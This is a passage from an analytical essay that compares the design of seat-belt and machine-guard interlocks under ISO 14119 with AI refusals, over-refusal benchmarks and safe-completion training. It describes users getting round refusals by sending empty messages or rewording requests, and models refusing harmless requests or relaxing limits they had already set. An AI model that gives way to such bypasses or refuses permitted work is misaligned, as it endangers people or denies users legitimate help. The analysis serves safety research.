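These answers give some support to both explanations for the 1974 revolt. The participants' acceptance of the gearshift version suggests that people tolerate an interlock more readily once they accept belts. Their continuing dislike of the ignition version suggests that the design also matters, since driving off without a belt is dangerous but starting the engine is not. However, the participants were a small group of volunteers who had driven only the gearshift version.

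IIHS then tested whether an interlock was necessary. It recruited 49 more part-time belt users and combined their results with those of the earlier trial, according to IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks*. Compared with Chevrolet's intermittent reminder, the gearshift interlock raised belt use by 16%, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Seat belt reminders as effective as interlocks* (2019). An interlock that limited the car's speed and two persistent reminders, one lasting 100 seconds and the other indefinitely, each raised it by 30 to 34%.

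The researchers had expected the interlocks to raise belt use more than the reminders. So had the 28 volunteers in *Consumer acceptance of enhanced seat belt reminders, a gearshift interlock* (Kidd and Singer, 2019), who tried several systems on a closed course. Kidd's explanation for the result is that many people forget their belts, and a persistent reminder is enough for them. The continuous buzzer of 1975 had also outperformed an interlock. AI developers should be careful about using reminders in the same way, because few people who ask a model for something dangerous have merely forgotten that it is dangerous.

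### What the law allows now

Congress relaxed the ban in 2012. Previously, a safety standard could not "require or allow" a manufacturer to comply by using a belt interlock. Under the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, a standard still may not require an interlock, but NHTSA can accept one as a way to comply. According to a note in the Code, Congress also dropped the eight-second limit on buzzers and ended belt interlocks' exemption from the general rule against disabling safety equipment.

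NHTSA has made little use of its new freedom on interlocks. In 2013 it rejected a petition from BMW, which wanted to use an interlock to meet some crash-safety requirements and build lighter, roomier cars. The agency wanted more research on whether such devices increase belt use.

NHTSA has instead returned to reminders. In January 2025, it issued a rule requiring stronger belt warnings in the front seats and new ones in the rear, which it estimated would save about 50 lives a year. Carmakers objected that they needed more time to redesign and test their systems. An interim rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026), postponed the deadline for most manufacturers to 1 September 2028. It also clarifies that the first audible warning for an unbelted person in a front seat may last longer than 30 seconds.

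## ISO 14119, the standard on defeating interlocks

NHTSA went ahead with the seat-belt interlock although many drivers in its trial had said they would disconnect it. Designers who follow ISO 14119 must ask in advance whether people will want to defeat an interlock, and then try to remove their reason for doing so.

DGUV reports that the findings of the German study of defeated guards, published by Apfeld and colleagues in 2006, helped to define the standard's measures against defeat. In an amendment to an earlier edition, ISO (2007) told designers to match their countermeasures to the likelihood of defeat and the danger it would cause. It also noted that adding a selectable operating mode, such as one for set-up, could remove the temptation to defeat the interlock.

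In the 2024 edition, the method is in clause 8, and Annex G gives designers optional guidance on assessing the motivation to defeat an interlock. Most public explanations describe the 2013 edition, which had this material in clause 7 and Annex H.

### The four steps

Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from a company that sells interlocks, divides the method into four steps:

1. Follow the standard's basic rules for designing and installing an interlock.
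2. Ask whether anyone would foreseeably have a motive to defeat it. If not, nothing more is needed.
3. If so, try to remove the motive by changing the design or adding an operating mode, for example for setting up, changing tools or finding faults.
4. If a motive remains, make the interlock harder to defeat.

The basic rules, now in clause 6, cover matters such as how to fasten a switch and how the door should operate it. If a closed door holds down a button that lets the machine run, a worker can tape the button down and run the machine with the door open. If the opening door instead presses a button that stops the machine, taping the button down only stops the machine. Görnemann (2016), in *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119*, a paper from the switch manufacturer SICK, adds that the opening door should force the switch's electrical contacts apart,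 so that the machine stops even if a fault has welded them together.

Some switches respond to any suitable magnet or piece of metal. Fortress Safety explains that designers may rely on the basic rules alone for such a switch only if they can reasonably expect nobody to defeat it.

The order of the steps matters because a worker who can't do the job with the door closed will probably find another way round a stronger lock, as Apfeld and colleagues also expected. Fortress Safety says the problem "just moves elsewhere". The company complained that a draft revision concentrated on stronger measures rather than on why operators want to defeat interlocks.

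The published edition only partly addresses this complaint. Clause 8 is titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", but about five of its seven pages cover measures that make defeat harder. Another four pages on motivation are in the optional annex.

### What an operator would gain

The assessment matrix behind Annex G comes from IFA, DGUV's research institute. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) explains how to use it. The assessor takes one safeguard at a time and lists the tasks it affects. For each task, the assessor asks someone who knows how to operate the machine what advantages defeating the safeguard would have for the work. Operators can probably answer this more honestly than a question about whether they would defeat the safeguard themselves.

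For each task, the assessor first asks whether the operator does it in a mode intended for it and whether it can be done without defeating the safeguard. If either answer is no, the incentive to defeat the safeguard is high, and the assessor needn't ask anything else about that task.

Otherwise, the operator imagines that the safeguard isn't there and rates each possible benefit, such as faster work or a better view. A score of 0 means no benefit, + a slight benefit and ++ a clear one. Each task then gets one of three results:

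| Incentive | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Every benefit scores 0 | The design needs no change |
| Present | At least one benefit scores + or ++ | The designer should look for improvements |
| High | The task is impossible without defeat, or people do it in a mode not intended for it | The machine is unsafe and the designer must improve it |

"Present" does not mean that somebody will defeat the safeguard. DGUV points out that this also depends on how much the safeguard bothers particular people and whether their firm tolerates defeat. When the incentive is low, somebody may still defeat the safeguard, but not because of the machine's design.

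The scale is crude because the difference between + and ++ never changes the result. A task that would go slightly faster gets the same result as one with a clear benefit in every column. The designer can still use the detailed scores to see which problem to fix first.

The result also depends on who fills in the matrix. A designer working alone may not know that operators often reach into the machine to free a stuck part, and a manufacturer has a commercial reason not to find a high incentive to defeat the interlock. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) therefore recommends involving the firms that will use the machine and their operators. IFA offers the matrix as a free web application, and DGUV's *MaSeM* advises that only people familiar with the machine's operation fill it in.

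AI developers could ask users a similar question. A nurse, a chemistry teacher and a security researcher could each list the tasks they use a model for and say what they would gain if it never refused. Their answers would show which tasks refusals prevent and which they only slow down.

### A lathe in the matrix

A hypothetical example is a computer-controlled lathe with an interlocked door and no set-up mode. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a similar case at one of the Quebec firms, where workers had defeated a lathe's movable guard to adjust the tool. The specialists marked both convenience and the lack of a suitable operating mode as incentives to defeat the guard.

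An experienced operator of our lathe might give these answers:

| Task | Possible without defeat? | Faster | Better view | Less effort | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load a workpiece | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Run a tested program | Yes | 0 | + | 0 | Present |
| Measure a part between cuts | Yes | + | 0 | + | Present |
| Clear metal shavings | Yes | ++ | 0 | + | Present |
| Align the tool with the workpiece turning | No | – | – | – | High |

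The door's overall result is "high", because DGUV's method takes the worst result for any task and forbids averaging. If the assessor counted low as 0, present as 1 and high as 2, the average of the five tasks would be 1, or "present". The designer might then think that improvements were optional, although nobody can set up the lathe without defeating its door switch. Weighting the tasks by time would hide the problem even more, since aligning the tool may take ten minutes and the program may then run all day.

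Apfeld and colleagues found that workers often don't restore a safeguard after the task that required them to defeat it. Once the operator has bypassed the door switch to align the tool, the lathe may run with its door open for the rest of the day, including during tasks for which the operator had no reason to bypass the switch. If workers always restored the safeguard, the danger would last only ten minutes, and an average might be reasonable.

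The designer first adds a set-up mode that lets the operator align the tool with the door open. This lowers the incentive to defeat the interlock for that task from "high" to "present". Some incentive remains because the operator would still save some time by working at full speed. A conveyor that carries away the shavings could reduce the need to clear them by hand, and a probe inside the lathe could measure parts with the door closed. A better window might remove the last reason to defeat the interlock while a program runs. If incentives remain after these changes, the designer moves to step four and makes the switch harder to defeat.

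### Set-up mode

Set-up mode lets parts of a machine move while the door is open, but other protection has to take over from the door. Otto (2019), in *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, an IFA checklist, lists three conditions:

- The automatic control is off, so the machine can't start the next step of a program by itself.
- The machine runs at lower speed or power, if possible.
- The operator uses an enabling device, a control that permits movement only while the operator holds it. With it, the operator either moves the machine in short steps, called inching, or turns an electronic handwheel.

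These conditions make an accident less likely because the operator decides when the machine moves, has more time to pull away, and can stop it by letting go. The speed limit has to be reliable, so the 2011 DGUV guide suggests drive controllers that enforce it as a safety function.

DGUV warns that without a suitable set-up mode, people will "inevitably" run the machine with defeated safeguards, and it holds the manufacturer responsible. Many manufacturers address the problem only in writing, by telling users to stop the machine before cleaning it or setting it up. But workers can often do these jobs faster or more thoroughly while the machine runs, so they open the guard and defeat the switch. For machines already in use, Otto suggests asking the manufacturer whether it can add another mode.

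A set-up mode can also be useless. The one on the milling machine that Apfeld and colleagues described was far too slow for the cutter. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* suggests reducing the speed, for example to a quarter of the maximum. Any fixed fraction will be too slow for some jobs and too dangerous for others, so the designer needs to find out what speed the task requires.

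Sometimes running the machine at the required speed with the door open is too dangerous, so the designer has to solve the problem another way. Otto suggests a peephole, camera or mirror when people need to watch the work and the guard blocks their view. The operator of that milling machine opened the door mainly to see into a recess, so a camera inside the machine might have let them keep it closed.

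Workers may use an added mode for tasks it wasn't meant for, so DGUV tells manufacturers to make this difficult or impossible. A low speed limit helps, since few people want to run production slowly. Apfeld and colleagues found that workers often misused the special mode for watching a process. According to DGUV, few technical safeguards are possible in that mode, so only the firm's own rules keep it within its intended limits. An exception to an AI refusal should also attract less misuse if it helps with little beyond its intended task.

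### Lowering the cost of opening a door

Designers can also remove a motive for defeating an interlock without adding an operating mode. The 2011 DGUV guide suggests that if operators often reach into a machine, a light curtain may suit them better than a door they have to keep opening and closing.

Some machines lose their position when an open door stops them, and others ruin the part they are working on. This gives operators a good reason to defeat the switch, even if they open the door only once a day. DGUV's checklist includes questions about whether work can restart immediately after someone opens a guard and whether the part is still usable. For machines that would lose their position, DGUV suggests a lock that keeps the guard closed when necessary.

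A machine that jams less often also gives people fewer reasons to open it. DGUV notes that workers sometimes defeat a safeguard because they don't know a safe way to fix a fault, and that good advice from the manufacturer considerably reduces the incentive. In those cases the machine itself may not need to change.

These remedies also apply to refusals. If a coding agent stops partway through a long job and loses its work whenever a filter blocks one command, its user has more reason to turn the filter off than if the agent can continue with the rest of the job.

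### Making the switch harder to defeat

Step four applies when some incentive to defeat the interlock remains. The designer can mount the switch out of reach, hide it, or put a shield in front of it. The designer can also permanently fasten the switch and the actuator (its counterpart on the door), or have the control system check for signs of defeat.

Görnemann reproduces the 2013 edition's table of measures. For some types of switch, the designer must choose at least one from a group of measures. Other measures are mandatory, and a second switch is only recommended. These are minimum requirements, so a dangerous machine may need more.

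A coded switch accepts only an actuator with the right shape, magnetic pattern or radio tag, which makes a substitute harder to find. ISO defines coding as low if there are 1 to 9 possible codes, medium for 10 to 1,000, and high for more than 1,000. According to Görnemann, the limits reflect real applications and discussions with manufacturers.

The number of codes matters because a worker may try an actuator from another machine. Suppose a workshop has 30 doors with random codes. With n possible codes, the chance that at least one of the other 29 actuators fits a particular switch is 1 − (1 − 1/n)²⁹. This is 97% with nine codes, 95% with ten, and 3% with 1,000. "Medium" coding can therefore give this workshop very little protection or quite a lot.

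Coding can't stop someone from unscrewing the door's own actuator and leaving it in the switch, since that actuator has the right code. The designer also has to fix the actuator permanently, for example with welds, glue, rivets or single-use screws. DGUV reports that switch manufacturers supply single-use screws but machine manufacturers usually don't use them. Fortress Safety reports that the draft revision no longer accepted security screws as permanent.

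Staff can't quickly replace a switch that is permanently fixed in place, so DGUV recommends other measures for switches that are likely to fail. Otherwise, a repair could keep the machine out of use for longer, giving staff another reason to bypass the switch.

A spare actuator lets someone get around both coding and permanent fixing. Otto tells firms to collect spares and lock them away or destroy them, and says manufacturers shouldn't supply them with the machine. But in the DGUV survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen manufacturers' employees defeat safeguards during installation or servicing. Several said that fitters had explained how to do it or that the machine had arrived with a substitute actuator.

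### Checks by the control system

A control system can sometimes detect defeat through a plausibility check, which compares the switch's signal with what the machine is doing. If an operator has to open the door to load each part, but the signal shows that the door has stayed closed for fifty parts, somebody has probably defeated the switch. A second switch on the same door allows another check, because the two signals differ when the door opens if a worker has defeated only one switch.

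The machine can also require a test. Engineering Update's *How to prevent operator bypass* describes one in which the operator must open and close each guard at the start of every shift. Someone who has taped an actuator to its switch has to put it back on the door for each test and tape it to the switch again afterwards. They can still defeat the interlock, but they have to redo the work every shift, which gives colleagues more chances to notice.

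Electromagnetic locks need a different measure. An electromagnet can hold a door closed, but someone who pulls hard enough can open the door without breaking anything. Görnemann explains that the standard requires the lock's holding force to be at least 1.3 times what the application needs, and that the machine must not restart promptly after someone has forced the door. The designer has three options:

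- a built-in delay of ten minutes
- a fault that clears only after someone has repaired or replaced the lock
- a similar delay in the machine's control system

The delay is meant to make an operator lose as much time by forcing an electromagnetic lock as by breaking and repairing a mechanical one. An operator who forces the door to save half a minute therefore loses ten minutes. DGUV's *Schutzzäune und Verriegelungseinrichtungen* (2014) lists the measures for electromagnetic locks as basic ones, so they belong to step one and apply even if the designer finds no motive to defeat the lock.

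A temporary block after an obvious jailbreak attempt might deter annoyed AI users in the same way. It would deter malicious users less, because they may be willing to wait ten minutes or may open another account.

### Determined attackers

ISO 14119's definition of defeat covers only foreseeable acts with everyday means, so the standard does not claim to make defeat impossible. Under the DGUV checklist, a safeguard is not adequately resistant if a worker can defeat it quickly with a coin, a wire or a replacement actuator, though having to make or buy a special tool or key does count as an effort.

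A good design can therefore still fail against someone who buys the right tool or understands the machine's wiring. This limit is sensible for most factories, because workers usually want to get a job done, and a safe way to do it removes their reason to defeat the interlock.

The limit is harder to apply to AI models because anyone can copy a published jailbreak. An attack that at first required great expertise can become a readily available object within days.

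### Do such standards reduce defeat?

Nobody seems to have measured whether following ISO 14119 reduces defeat. The literature review in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* found no indication that anyone had tested the IFA matrix or two comparable checklists, and the paper's own trial tested a different tool. The standard's approach fits the reasons workers give for defeating guards, but that doesn't show how much it helps.

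The best-known finding on design rules is that half of the defeated machines in the 2006 German study carried the CE mark, which DGUV emphasises in its 2011 guide. DGUV says that a machine is not allowed to carry the mark if people have a high incentive to defeat its safeguards. Buyers therefore can't rely on the mark to predict whether people will defeat them.

It does not show that the rules had no effect, because nobody counted how many machines without defeated safeguards had the mark. If half of all machines in those workshops had it, marked and unmarked machines were equally likely to have a defeated safeguard. If 70% had it, marked machines were less than half as likely as unmarked ones to have a defeated safeguard, and if 30% had it, they were more than twice as likely.

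The study also didn't test the present method. Its machines were older than the 2007 amendment and the 2013 standard, and its results were a reason to write better rules.

The later DGUV survey, in which most respondents thought defeat had declined, doesn't settle the matter either. Managers, training and machines may all have changed in those ten years. Few of the machines would have been designed under the 2013 edition, which fully replaced its European predecessor around mid-2015. DGUV says a firm may keep a machine for 20 or 30 years, so if firms replace machines at a steady rate, only 20 to 30% of those in use in 2021 would date from after mid-2015.

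The same survey asked what helps most to prevent defeat. DGUV reports that 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, such as control systems that detect defeat, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment by management. The next most common technical choice was safeguards that are harder to defeat, at 53.5%, while 41.5% chose safeguards that are easier to work with. These specialists seem to trust obstacles and detection more than the order of the standard's steps would suggest. But most of them were responsible for safety, and operators might have answered differently.

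A direct test would be fairly simple. A manufacturer could add a set-up mode to a randomly chosen half of the machines of one model. A year later, inspectors would need to visit unannounced and count the defeated switches in both groups. AI developers could run a similar experiment more easily, because they can give randomly chosen users a model that refuses less and check their records for jailbreak attempts.

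### The EU rules from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Defeating of safeguards* quotes the parts relevant to defeat. Guards must not be easy to bypass and must block the view of the work as little as possible. They must also allow essential work, such as changing tools and maintenance, if possible without anyone removing the guard or disabling a protective device. Operators who have to intervene must be able to do so easily and safely.

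Much of this was already in the old directive, which DGUV's checklist for manufacturers cites for rules on visibility and on defeat by simple means. So there is little reason to expect these provisions alone to change how often workers defeat guards.

A bigger change is that, where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems will have to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard, such as an outsider breaking into a machine's controls over a network. This goes beyond ISO 14119's concern with workers and everyday tools, and brings machine designers closer to the problem that AI developers face. Designers still have to prepare only for attempts that are reasonably foreseeable.

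The regulation also applies after the sale. According to IBF Solutions, a manufacturer that learns that people regularly bypass a safeguard will have to find out why and, if necessary, take technical or organisational measures. German manufacturers already have a general duty to monitor their products, which DGUV interprets as including defeated safeguards. If manufacturers across the EU record what they find, they could compare defeat rates before and after a design change. But they will have to look for defeated safeguards themselves, since a firm that tolerates them has little reason to report them.

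## Over-refusal, and partial answers in place of refusals

Designers who follow ISO 14119 try to remove people's reasons for defeating an interlock before making it harder to defeat. AI developers can do something similar by training models to refuse fewer harmless requests and by replacing some refusals with partial answers, which give the safe part of what a user asked for and withhold the rest.

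### Harmless requests that look harmful

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that look harmful and counting how many it refuses. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a process only wants to stop a frozen program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse.

Two well-known sets of such requests, XSTest and OR-Bench, date from 2024. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which audits models for both over-refusal and harmful answers, describes the requests in both sets as harmless in context but worded in ways that seem risky. OR-Bench revealed large differences between families of models. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), it also showed that models that refused more of the harmful requests tended to refuse more of the harmless ones too, a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

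A model can become both safer and more helpful by learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Without that improvement, it can refuse more of the harmful requests only by refusing more of the harmless ones too.

A test of over-refusal also needs some harmful requests, since a model that answers everything never over-refuses. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) used both kinds to compare training methods for models that reason before they answer. One existing method, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones. Another, R2D, made models refuse far more harmful requests, but often many more harmless ones too. The paper's own method balanced the two better, though it still caused some over-refusal.

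The paper ranks the methods by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. The second share depends heavily on what proportion of requests are harmful. When few are, most refusals can be needless, just as most blocks by Claude Code's classifier can be false alarms. A high F1 score on a test with many harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to everyday use.

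### Over-refusal rates in 2026

In Anthropic's own tests, its recent models almost never refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and for harmful requests in the same areas. Anthropic tested each model on its own and then on claude.ai, its chat website, where the model also receives standing instructions, some of them about safety.

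| Model | Helped with harmful requests (model alone) | Helped with harmful requests (claude.ai) | Refused harmless requests (model alone) | Refused harmless requests (claude.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Compared with each other, these four models show little sign of the trade-off between safety and over-refusal that OR-Bench found. Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests most often in both settings but was not the safest model in either. The trade-off does appear when each model is compared across the two settings, because all four were safer on claude.ai and refused harmless requests more often there.

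The increase in needless refusals seems fairly small. Suppose Fable 5.1 receives 10,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and 100 harmful ones. Using the model on claude.ai would add 34 needless refusals and prevent about five harmful answers, or roughly seven needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad those five answers would have been.

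Rates this close to zero may also mean that the test has become too easy. Anthropic ran it without its separate production filters, which also block some harmless requests. Anthropic expects its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1 to keep doing this, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a biology filter that had blocked too many ordinary questions.

Over-refusal can also rise in one kind of work while staying low elsewhere. In tests of Claude Code on cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

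OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the company's earlier models and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. Astra also added fewer excessive or judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would miss.

### What users do after a refusal

After a refusal, a user can rephrase the request, give up, try another model or attempt a jailbreak. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) looked for these reactions in two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which cover 15 mostly older models.

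People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so comparing all users who met a refusal with all users who got an answer would be misleading. Kireyev relied instead on the fact that models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, Vicuna-13b twice received an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. It refused once, and the user left; the other time it complied, and the user carried on. Across many conversations matched this way, the difference in what users do next should be due to the refusal, as long as the matching captures everything else that matters about the request.

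Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Matching made a large difference for some models. Refused users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue, but only about 3 points of that remained after adjustment. For GPT-4, the effect fell from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 9.8 points in the January 2024 version.

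A user who stops typing may not have given up, though. They may have opened a new conversation or switched to a competitor's model, and the measure can't detect either. One company's logs can't show how many people switch models after a refusal.

Some users stay after a refusal only to try again. One group of WildChat users sent GPT-3.5 Turbo many risky requests, and 41% of their messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. Defeating a refusal this way probably takes less effort than defeating any interlock. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request, so about 87% of this group's messages after a refusal were further attempts.

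Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3% of this group's non-empty messages after a refusal, compared with 4.6% after an answer. In the other groups, at most 5.5% of messages after a refusal were empty. The higher rate of jailbreak tactics after refusals fits the idea that refusals push people towards jailbreaks, but doesn't prove it, because persistent users may be more likely both to meet refusals and to use such tactics. Kireyev also warns that both collections come from platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so ordinary customers may behave differently.

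### How users judge refusals

People also dislike refusals when researchers ask for their opinion. Kireyev cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. Refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's share of wins from 36% to 8%. Voters saw another model's reply next to the refusal, which probably made the refusal look worse than it would in an ordinary chat.

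*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that people in earlier user studies generally preferred refusals that gave an explanation and suggested alternatives. Similarly, in Kireyev's data for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, a terse refusal lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 points and a long one by 9.6. But refusal length was not randomly assigned, so the model may have given long refusals to different kinds of request than terse ones.

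*Let Them Down Easy!* found that the type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in people's views of what the model should do, while the user's motive, harmless or malicious, explained 0.04%. So people seem to have judged the refusal mostly by what they received, whether or not the request deserved an answer. User ratings can therefore help a developer decide how to refuse, but they are a poor guide to which requests to refuse.

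### How many refused users have a legitimate task?

The German study of defeated machine guards gave a rough idea of how many workers had no safe way to do the job. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for AI users whose requests are refused or for those who jailbreak models.

Conversation logs can't easily supply one, because people with different motives may type the same question. OpenAI has a classifier that sorts requests into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning they could serve either purpose. But the classifier reads only the request, and OpenAI says it tends to label some arguably dual-use requests as malicious. The dual-use group matters most here, and that label means only that the intent is unclear.

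The German inspectors could look at a machine and see whether the work was possible with its guard closed. AI researchers could similarly collect real tasks from users and check how many a model will complete without a jailbreak. This would show how much honest work the refusals prevent, though not what share of refused users are honest.

### Why guessing intent fails

Until recently, OpenAI trained its models to answer a request in full if it seemed innocent and to refuse it if it seemed malicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company changed its method.

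The paper's main example is a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a small amount of pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, from 25 metres away. When the user phrased the request as a dry engineering problem, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, answered with calculations and a list of components. It refused outright when the user began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and then asked for the same information.

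The answer was equally dangerous in both cases, however politely or technically someone asked for it, but the model's response depended on the wording, which the user controls. A malicious user who knows the technical vocabulary gets a full answer that is refused to an amateur who is planning a legal display and writes plainly. The amateur's obvious next step is to reword the question until it works.

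Better judgment of intent would not fully solve the problem, because the user's intent often can't be determined from the text of a request. Such requests are common in biology and cybersecurity. When the model could only comply or refuse, OpenAI's policy writers had to choose between refusing whole subjects, such as virology, and allowing some dangerous answers.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI introduced an alternative, safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It trains the model to judge whether its reply would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user means harm. The training has two stages.

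In the first stage, the model learns from examples. OpenAI gives a model a request together with the written safety policy for that subject, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and tells it to consult the policy before replying. It can choose among three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which stays general and leaves out operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it
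- a refusal that briefly gives a reason and suggests something else, if even a partial answer would be unsafe

OpenAI discards the unsafe replies and trains the new model on the rest. It removes the policy from the examples, so the model has to learn to apply the policy without being given it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. One grading model scores each reply for safety (*s*) from 0 to 1, with 0 for a severe violation of the policy and intermediate scores for minor ones. Another scores its helpfulness (*h*), also from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high *h* either by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for instance with a clear explanation and good alternatives. The reward is the product:

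*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores for the fireworks request show what this rewards:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a few forbidden details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores stops helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. If OpenAI added them instead, the dangerous answer would earn 1.0, almost as much as the flat refusal's 1.1. This scoring also rewards the model for doing better than a flat refusal, which refusal training did not.

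The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but a model can raise its reward with a minor violation if helpfulness rises by a larger proportion than safety falls. How often this happens depends on how harshly the grader marks minor violations.

The user's intent still matters. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, then under the policy the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

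### Results against refusal-trained models

Yuan and colleagues first compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which they had trained identically except for the safety training. They then compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The first comparison is the better test of the method because the released models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT conversations, and another model graded the replies. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

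Helpfulness also rose, most of all on malicious requests, where the safe-completion version scored over a point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. That gain calls for some caution, because a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2. A model could therefore gain a point just by adding advice that a malicious user doesn't want. The gains on benign and dual-use requests, which matter more to honest users, were statistically significant but small. The averages also leave out every reply that the grader considered unsafe.

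The grader applied the same OpenAI policy as the training reward, so a model could have learned to score well with that kind of grader without becoming safer. To check this, Yuan and colleagues asked human reviewers who had not seen the policy to rate replies to 2,000 of the requests. In the controlled comparison, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other more helpful in 30%. These results are fairly convincing evidence that OpenAI did not simply trade safety for helpfulness.

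The new models' failures also tended to be less severe. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. When a general answer goes too far, it is likely to reveal a detail or two, whereas a model that mistakes a malicious user for an innocent one answers in full.

None of these tests shows whether partial answers reduce jailbreaking. The reviewers were judging other people's requests, so they couldn't say whether the reply would have let the person asking finish a job. The interlock research suggests that this matters most.

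### One request, two replies

A flat refusal of the fireworks request gives every user the same response. A technician preparing a permitted display learns nothing from it, not even where to look next, and neither does a student with a physics exercise.

GPT-5 answered the technical version of the request differently. It declined to give currents, resistances or the chance of a misfire. It referred the user to the fire-safety standards for displays, manufacturer's data sheets and certified firing systems, and recommended working under a licensed pyrotechnician. It also offered to write a list of questions for suppliers, or a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers.

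The technician can finish the job with this reply, because anyone who runs a legal display can get the data sheet. The template would probably satisfy the student. Someone building a bomb gets much less from this reply than from o3's. They could look for a data sheet too, but then they would have to deal with suppliers and licensing authorities, who can check things a chatbot can't.

The reply is still closer to a refusal with suggestions than to a partial answer, because the user has to send another message to get anything useful. OpenAI's policy on car theft is a clearer example of a partial answer. If someone asks which methods car thieves use most, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but not instructions. That overview is all a car owner needs to know what to guard against, and it is of little use to a thief.

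### A machine at limited speed

A partial answer is like set-up mode on a machine, which lets the machine move slowly while the guard door is open. In both cases the designer accepts that people have a reason to go past the guard and gives them a less dangerous way to do it.

The set-up mode on the German milling machine was far too slow for the cutter, so the operator defeated the door switch anyway. This suggests that a partial answer that is too general for the task will have the same effect. A security tester who needs to know whether a particular attack works on a particular server can't do much with an overview of good practice.

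A numerical example shows what a partial answer has to achieve. Suppose one in every 100 people who send a certain request means harm. A full answer gives each honest user 1 unit of benefit but lets the malicious user do 200 units of harm.

| Reply to all 100 users | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 99 | 200 | −101 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the benefit, a twentieth of the harm | 49.5 | 10 | +39.5 |
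| Half the benefit, half the harm | 49.5 | 100 | −50.5 |

A partial answer that reduces benefit and harm in the same proportion is never the best choice. If the full answer does more good than harm, giving all of it is better, and if it does more harm than good, refusing is better. Partial answers are useful only when the part that honest users need differs from the part that makes the answer dangerous. A partial answer can therefore help the car owner, but not a virologist whose work requires the dangerous details. To help the virologist, the developer has to establish who is asking.

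Set-up mode has a large advantage over a partial answer because the machine's drive controller enforces the speed limit whatever the operator says. A model decides again with every message. When Anthropic's policy experts reviewed long conversations with Fable 5.1's underlying model, they found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It also accepted harmful requests somewhat more readily than its predecessor when users presented them as, for example, academic exercises. A partial answer shows the user which detail is missing, and so what to ask for next.

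### Partial answers in current models

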